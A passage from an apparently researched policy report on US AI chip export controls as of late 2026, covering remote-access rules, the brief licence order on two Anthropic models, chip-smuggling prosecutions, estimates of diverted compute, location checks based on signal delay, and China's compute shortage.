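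The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such developers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips.

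BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements had been legal. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could object that BIS was changing the rules after the fact. Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which select products in online shops or videos on social media, so a company like ByteDance can keep running its apps from overseas data centres. The same chips can also train a language model, so BIS will have to find out what tenants are using them for. The rule also appears not to cover rentals inside the United States, because delivering a chip to a data centre in Virginia isn't an export.

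Its second main part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence as long as the government receives monthly reports. The requirement therefore mainly burdens local operators, which gives their American competitors an advantage.

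BIS also gave chip factories fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption, especially when the designer comes from a country subject to licence requirements. It threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

| Proposed transaction | Treatment in December 2026 |
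|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a private company in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the January conditions are met |
| B200s from the United States to the same company | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| H200s to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| H200s to a data centre in Japan that will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
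| H200s to the same data centre, which will rent out only 500 to Chinese developers | No licence needed for remote access |
| H200s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | Licence needed because of the destination |
| H200s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence, but regular reports |

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule's text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS may have emphasised that others wrote the rule because it disagrees with it. This could matter, since BIS will decide the licence applications.

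Congress could still make the restriction harder to challenge or withdraw by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Operators could then no longer argue that the statute doesn't cover renting. Morales mentioned a bill that was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, but any such bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Until Congress acts, this administration or the next can withdraw the November rule as easily as BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

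### Controls on models

The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control model weights. BIS created a new technology classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. Open-weight models were exempt because a licence requirement can't restrict access to a file that anyone can download.

This control, which BIS never enforced, would have applied to a company that sent its weights to a data centre abroad, but not to a customer who only asked the model questions.

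The Commerce Department went much further on 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export or transfer the models, or to make them available to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to access to a model as well as to the model itself.

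Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, cited in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, Americans included, within hours. It did so because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A French engineer in San Francisco counts as foreign unless she is a permanent resident, so knowing where a customer is would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider checking the nationality of everyone who uses their models, but a business customer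 may have thousands of employees behind one account.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, including by informing a single person that a licence is required. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees a risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries.

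Neither ground fits the order perfectly. The power in section 4817 covers technologies that several government departments have identified together. But according to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. His answer is easier to defend under section 744.22, which has no such procedure. That section is aimed at particular countries, however, and the order also covered Britons and Canadians.

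The department soon eased the order by authorising release of the models to specific trusted partners. Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, after eighteen days. In a second letter, he confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports or deemed exports of either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The best argument for the order is that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). A frontier model has both civilian and military uses, and these controls are meant for such technology. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreign users dangerous hacking abilities, they had reason to act at once, and a letter takes effect much faster than a new rule.

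Anthropic replied that the order might result from a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a statutory process for doing so, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Such a process could set a standard in advance and apply it to every developer. The order applied only to Anthropic, so a competitor could keep selling an equally capable model.

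BIS's past opinions also support a legal objection. For years BIS had held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not receive an export, provided that he cannot download the software and gets no code or controlled technology, as Wiley explains. This applies to Claude's customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The objection is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may work with the weights or know how the company trained the model. No court ruled on these questions before the withdrawal.

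The order was also a clumsy way to keep Chinese intelligence away from Claude. Anthropic already refused to serve China, and the people who got in used false accounts, which a licence requirement doesn't make easier to detect. Disabling the models kept them out, but it also shut out every legitimate customer. A narrower order, such as one requiring Anthropic to verify the identity of users who want the most dangerous cyber capabilities, would have addressed the stated risk more directly.

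In November BIS deleted classification 4E091 along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The export rules no longer have a category for model weights, so the Commerce Department would probably have to send another letter to restrict a particular model quickly.

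## Chip smuggling: prosecutions, estimates and ways to track chips

American export rules determine who may buy an advanced chip, but BIS has no automatic way to find out where the chip goes after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the rules assume officials can detect diversion through third countries but don't give them the means to do so. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking chips by radio, notes that in several recent cases investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

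### How servers reach China

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or to a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that responsibility weakens along this chain. Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a later diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the reseller's plans, though warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, oblige the seller to ask questions. A foreign reseller is also liable. BIS can fine it without another government's help, but prosecutors need to have its managers extradited to put them on trial.

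Smugglers try to look like ordinary resellers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a common pattern in five American prosecutions: companies that appeared legitimate, shipments through Southeast Asia and relabeled goods.

The case against Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles, follows that pattern. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others used the company to buy restricted servers and send them to Malaysia and Singapore. The paperwork named acceptable users and destinations, but the servers allegedly went on to China without a licence. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that one order of 27 servers was worth about $7.6 million. Between January and October 2024, two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176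 million. Shipping companies normally carry goods rather than buy them, so payments of that size suggest that they were paying on someone else's behalf.

A grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. He is charged with conspiring to violate export-control laws, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors put the total at more than $300 million. An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold the equipment to the Chinese government, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). That is a more serious claim than selling to a private Chinese company, and no court has tested it. Agents arrested Lui nearly two years after the last payment Kovar lists, which left ample time to install or resell the servers.

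### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

Every value in this table comes from prosecutors' accusations.

| Case | Charges | Value | Chips | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles | August 2025 | not given | Restricted Nvidia GPUs | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Super Micro's co-founder and others | March 2026, extended in December 2026 | About $2.5 billion | Reportedly B200 and H200 | Servers bought for Megaspeed and other customers, then shipped to China |
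| Greg Lui, EarthMade Computer | September 2026 | More than $300 million | A100, H100, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | Malaysia and Singapore |

The two defendants in the Los Angeles case allegedly shipped chips for almost three years before they were charged, from October 2022, the month of the first broad chip controls, to July 2025.

The EarthMade list includes the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which Nvidia sells mainly for gaming. Nvidia released the RTX 5090 in January 2025, after the period Kovar gives for the scheme, so one of the two accounts is probably incomplete.

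The Super Micro case is by far the largest of the three. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who had managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Super Micro's shares fell 20% the next day, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026).

Prosecutors allege that the conspirators deceived an American inspector by setting up replicas that did not work after the real servers had left for China. They allegedly attached the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas, so counting boxes and reading stickers would not have revealed the substitution. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

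On 17 November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments said that seventeen defendants in six investigations had faced charges under the Trump administration for smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors" (Department of Justice, 2026). The count of defendants includes everyone charged, whether or not they were convicted, and comes from departments that were promoting their own record.

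### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company where Alice Huang was an executive, in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

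The departments published this timeline to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. Eight days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its investigation after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened (*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). The two accounts are partly compatible, since people at Commerce could have seen a handover to the Justice Department as a halt. But the departments did not mention the lawyer, so their statement doesn't settle whether Nvidia influenced the decision.

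Megaspeed said it had cooperated with the inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist. According to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then said his country would continue its own investigation. Malaysia was also investigating the trade in Nvidia chips, and a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

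In his Senate testimony of 3 December, Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR reported that he had never acknowledged this before. He blamed the length of the supply chain and said the diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them.

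Huang said servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. When Nvidia checked its shipments to Megaspeed, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", he said (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

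Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of having lied when he said earlier that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. He replied that he had believed the statement when he made it. In her opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Warren also asked why the government had let him put profits ahead of national security. Nvidia had a commercial reason not to investigate Megaspeed closely, because Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of its chips. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed almost a year and a half before the affair became public.

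Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, and that the company had helped with investigations of other firms, ABC News reported. His statement is weaker evidence than an acquittal or the result of a full investigation. The department had not formally investigated Huang before his reinstatement, and Blanche relied on inquiries into Super Micro and Megaspeed in which Nvidia was not a target, according to The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Investigators examining a company's customers may find evidence against the company, but they would be less likely to search for it.

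Two days after Blanche spoke, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national, to the Super Micro case in a new indictment (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). Faisal's *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026) cites reports that the servers contained B200 and H200 chips.

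The new charges cast doubt on Huang's belief that Megaspeed was innocent, but they don't prove that he lied. Prosecutors can obtain bank records and messages that a supplier never sees. They did not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

### How many chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. An analyst has to combine several kinds of records, and each has a different weakness.

Court files are the most detailed source on chip smuggling. They may give the number of servers, their price and the dates, but they cover only schemes that investigators discovered. Adding up the cases gives a minimum for the amount smuggled, if the charges are true and no two cases cover the same goods.

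Chinese sellers' advertisements for restricted chips show prices and roughly indicate availability. The number of advertisements can overstate supply, because several sellers may advertise the same server and some may have none to sell. Prices can be more useful, because a small difference between the Chinese and the official price suggests that buyers can get smuggled chips easily.

Trade data can show when a country imports far more servers than its data centres could hold. However, Malaysia and Singapore also re-export servers lawfully, and customs categories often group AI servers with other computers. Sales records are more precise. If an auditor knew how many chips Nvidia and the server builders had delivered to Megaspeed, an honest count of the chips in its data centres would show how many were unaccounted for.

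Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The order in the EarthMade case makes it possible to turn such sums into approximate numbers of chips. It priced each server at:

$7.6 million / 27 ≈ $281,000

A server holds eight chips, so this is about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 28,000 chips, or about 14,000 if Chinese buyers paid twice as much.

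The following table applies the EarthMade price to the other sums, assuming every chip is an H100 or H200. It compares the chips' processing power, in TPP, with that of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. One H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20.

| Alleged or estimated diversion | Servers | Chips | Equivalent in H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 917 servers | 917 | 7,300 | 49,000 |
| $300 million (EarthMade) | 1,070 | 8,500 | 57,000 |
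| $1 billion (three months to July 2025) | 3,600 | 28,000 | 190,000 |
| $2.5 billion (Super Micro case) | 8,900 | 71,000 | 475,000 |

These figures are rough. EarthMade allegedly also sold A100s and gaming cards, which are less powerful than the H100. B200 servers cost more than EarthMade's, so $2.5 billion probably bought fewer than 71,000 chips, although each B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100. The rows can't be added together because they may include some of the same servers.

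Even the smaller cases would matter to a single developer. DeepSeek needed about 2.79 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model. If all of EarthMade's chips had been H100s, they could have done that work in two weeks:

2,790,000 / 8,500 ≈ 328 hours

Comparing chips by total processing performance (TPP) exaggerates the advantage of smuggled chips over legal ones for running trained models, because the legal H20 has fast memory, which helps with that task. Chinese companies can now apply for H200s, but smuggling remains attractive for obtaining B200s, which BIS presumptively refuses to license, and for military buyers who can't get a licence for any chip.

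Multiplying the $1 billion estimate by four would also give an unreliable annual total. The United States stopped sales of the H20 that April, so some Chinese buyers may have turned to smugglers during those months and gone back to legal chips later.

Seizures are an even worse guide to the total. Customs officers can seize a server only while it is in transit or in storage, and most of the alleged shipments came to light long after delivery. A large seizure may mean that smuggling has grown, that officers searched more or that they received one good tip. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so investigators following payments and supply chains would miss them. Working out the total from seizures would require knowing what share of smuggled chips officers catch, which cannot be calculated without the total.

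### Paperwork and inspections

The cheapest remedy is to check documents. An auditor picks some chips at random and traces them from the manufacturer to the final data centre, comparing the licence, invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge papers and hide who owns a company. Document checks work best against careless exporters. A seller can also look up a new customer's owners and past business before the sale, and refuse if a company with no data centre orders a thousand servers. But this check doesn't show what the customer does with the servers afterwards.

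Inspections can detect a diversion after delivery. Inspectors compare serial numbers in the data centre with those in the export records. After the Super Micro case, they should also switch machines on, look for altered labels and confirm the identity of everyone present. Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections highly effective but too expensive for routine use. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work.

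Inspecting by video would save travel, but a smuggler could replace the camera feed with an artificial one. The auditor can make this harder by giving employees unexpected instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

Another proposal reverses the inspection. BIS would keep a register of who owns each chip, pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in China would be hard to bring back in time. If a company has secretly sold a share f of its chips and BIS requests n of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is:

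1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of a company's chips are missing, 20 requests give an 88% chance of detecting the loss, and 30 give a 96% chance. A small sample can therefore expose a large diversion, even at a company with many thousands of chips. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, 30 requests give a 26% chance.

Removing a chip from a working server is inconvenient, but data centres already do it to replace faulty ones. Staff at an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could lend a replacement while it examines the original. Keeping the register accurate would be harder, since foreign resellers would have to report each sale. A smuggler could also put a missing chip's serial number on another chip, so embassy staff would need training and equipment to detect fakes.

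### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A chip's response time can also help prove where it is. Advanced AI chips each contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies the chip. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

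Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum:

⅔ × 300,000 km/s = 200,000 km/s = 200 km per millisecond

The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows a distance of at most 100 km. For a round-trip time t, in milliseconds:

maximum distance = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t km

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 km of that server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond by fibre. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add delays, so the chip is usually closer than the calculated limit.

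A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Whoever runs the check has to set a time limit that chips at their approved sites can nearly always meet. A smuggler can exploit that leeway by leaving equipment at the approved site that forwards the server's request to a chip in China and returns the chip's signed reply. Because the signature is genuine, the server can detect the relay only from the extra delay.

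Rajaraman and colleagues calculate how long a relay can be without breaking the time limit. If T is the limit, Tₘᵢₙ is the fastest honest reply and c is the speed of light in fibre, the distance is:

d = c × (T − Tₘᵢₙ) / 2

On ordinary 5G, their simulation put the difference between T and Tₘᵢₙ at 39.28 milliseconds:

200 × 39.28 / 2 ≈ 3,900 km

That would be enough to hide a relay from Singapore to Shenzhen. A 5G service designed for short delays reduced the difference to 2.60 milliseconds and the distance to 260 km. In the simulation, this version rejected every reply relayed over 300 km of fibre. The paper describes the formula as an estimate, not a guarantee, partly because the fastest and slowest replies in a limited sample may not be the true extremes.

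Rajaraman and colleagues' design would put a 5G radio inside the same package as the chip and give each data centre its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier. The chip would receive a short permit to compute after each successful check and stop when the permit ran out. About one legitimate reply in a thousand would arrive too late, so a single miss would only cause a pause, and the system would flag a chip after nine misses in a thousand checks. The radio would make the measurement more precise, but the design does not exist in hardware. The researchers simulated one device per cell, while a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The design also cannot help with chips that smugglers already have.

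Simpler versions of the delay check are closer to use. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia confirmed that it was developing location software that uses delays and would appear first on its Blackwell chips. Huang told the Senate that the company had "developed and deployed" a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. But data centre operators choose whether to install Nvidia's fleet-management software, and they can remove it. It would therefore be more useful for helping honest customers find missing chips than for stopping smuggling by dishonest ones.

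Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. These costs are small compared with the alleged value of EarthMade's servers alone. Placing many landmark servers near countries such as Malaysia would shorten the delays expected from chips that are really there, leaving less time to relay a signal from elsewhere. The network would also need protection, since an attacker who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements.

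A delay check cannot locate a chip that is switched off. A server shipped from a warehouse in Singapore to China in its original box is not checked on the way, and its absence from the network looks the same as a late installation. For the same reason, a delay check could have missed the boxes that Megaspeed reportedly did not want opened. BIS could require new chips to report from their registered address within a fixed number of weeks, and send an inspector if they did not.

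### What bills would require, and who might object

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Secretary require location verification for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The verification methods must be "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect, but the bill does not prescribe a technology, so a delay check like Nvidia's might qualify. Whether optional software would be enough would depend on how the department writes the rules. When Huang testified, Congress was also considering the AI Overwatch Act, another bipartisan bill that would tighten chip export controls. Like the bills on distillation and remote access, both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

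Huang's remark about his customers' customers' customer is a reasonable objection to holding chipmakers responsible for every resale, since Nvidia has no contract with most later buyers. It is a weaker objection to location checks, which can locate a chip without identifying its buyer. Chipmakers have better grounds to worry about designs that can disable a chip. A fault or a hacked server could shut down an honest customer's data centre, and foreign buyers may prefer a supplier whose products an American agency can't switch off.

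The problem would be greater for Beijing. Ansari lists national sovereignty among the main obstacles to governing AI through hardware. Chinese companies can now legally buy H200s for data centres inside China. If those chips had to respond regularly to an American server, they would reveal their location, and with permits like those Rajaraman and colleagues propose, Washington could turn them off. China's security minister already calls the export controls a blockade. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to keep such chips out of government and military systems, or to push companies towards domestic chips.

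## Whether chip controls slow Chinese AI developers

Chip controls slow Chinese AI developers if they leave China with fewer or weaker chips, if smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips don't make up the difference, and if the remaining shortage of compute weakens or delays Chinese models. Chinese developers are clearly short of compute, but it is less clear how much of the shortage comes from American rules, since the Chinese government has also kept chips out and Chinese companies have less money to spend. The effect on models is the hardest to measure.

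### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies largely on customs records.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Epoch measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing power. Google held about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million and about 1 million for Chinese companies. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Adding the 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch estimates smugglers had delivered by then would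 raise the Chinese share to about 8%.

Export controls may not be the only reason Chinese developers are short of chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Even without controls, Chinese developers would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors.

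But some Chinese developers have money and still can't get the chips they want. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round, 40% of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. An analyst at the bank Maybank told Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, that buyers like DeepSeek still wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

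### The H200s that did not arrive

Washington has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 2026, but few of the chips seem to be arriving. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia confirmed it had stopped shipping them despite receiving some licences. They also cite a Reuters report of 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong.

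The shipment of 600,000 H200s alone would have added 600,000 H100 equivalents, since the two chips have the same processing power. American controls did not directly keep those chips out. Chinese officials may have refused them because earlier controls had shown that Washington could cut off the supply at any time, in which case the controls indirectly helped keep the chips out. Officials may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales, and they could have refused the chips for that reason even without American controls.

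In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues for keeping the controls, partly because three million H200s would exceed China's own output until 2028 or 2029.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei would produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's share would be less than 4% of Nvidia's total compute, or 6% at the high end of Epoch's range. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will make 1–2% as much advanced compute as the United States, according to Feith in *AI American Dream*.

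American controls on chipmaking equipment account for part of this. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Chinese practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

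Memory currently limits Huawei more tightly. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks. Chinese firms acquired more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates this year's production of each type of chip from the memory available for it.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
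|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips depend on foreign HBM. Half use slower memory, which suits them to processing a user's prompt but makes them worse at generating the answer. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source.

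Epoch estimates that Huawei would make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei in 2028, which is implausible, Huawei's output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. These projections assume that both companies broadly follow their published plans, and forecasts of factory output several years ahead are often wrong. But Huawei would have to exceed its projected output many times over to match Nvidia.

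Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which draws on satellite images and company disclosures. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Chips rented abroad

After the first controls in 2022, Chinese companies increasingly rented compute in other countries. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI compute available to these companies by November 2026. The Institute for Progress had projected that this rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

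These estimates are fairly consistent. China had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and Huawei was expected to add nearly 900,000 in 2026. Another 1 million rented abroad bring the total to about 3.5 million, fewer than Google had a year earlier. Rented chips make up 28% of that total.

Until November, the controls moved some of Chinese developers' compute abroad without taking it away. The new American rule on large rentals could cut off both the million H100 equivalents already in use and the 1.8 million that would have been added in 2027, about twice Huawei's output this year. Some of this compute will remain available, because BIS can grant licences and small rentals don't need one.

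The rule had effects within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. According to the Maybank analyst, start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from their Chinese rivals. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in data centres in China and are better placed.

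### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2026 he told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to minutes seen by Zhang (*DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). He estimated that China's AI industry was six to eighteen months behind, mainly for lack of compute (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. But the meeting was meant to be private, so he was probably not trying to influence American policy.

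Two days after BIS released the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to compute could lengthen the time Tencent needs for a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors. He said the company's cloud income and its capacity to run finished models were unaffected for now (卫夕指北, *腾讯Q3财报电话会*, 2026). Lau also expected Chinese chip suppliers to catch up (Caixin, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年*, 2026). The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might scale back its long-term target for new data centres.

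Executives of listed companies can get into trouble for misleading shareholders, so these warnings deserve some weight. But they are forecasts, and an executive who blames Washington in advance has an excuse if the next model disappoints. Tencent is also under financial pressure. It went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion in one quarter, partly because it prepaid for compute.

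In November, DeepSeek cut off long conversations for non-paying users and set daily limits, reportedly to save compute (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). A popular free service could run short of compute in any country, but a Chinese company has fewer ways to buy more, and its researchers can't run experiments on chips that are serving free users.

### From less compute to later models

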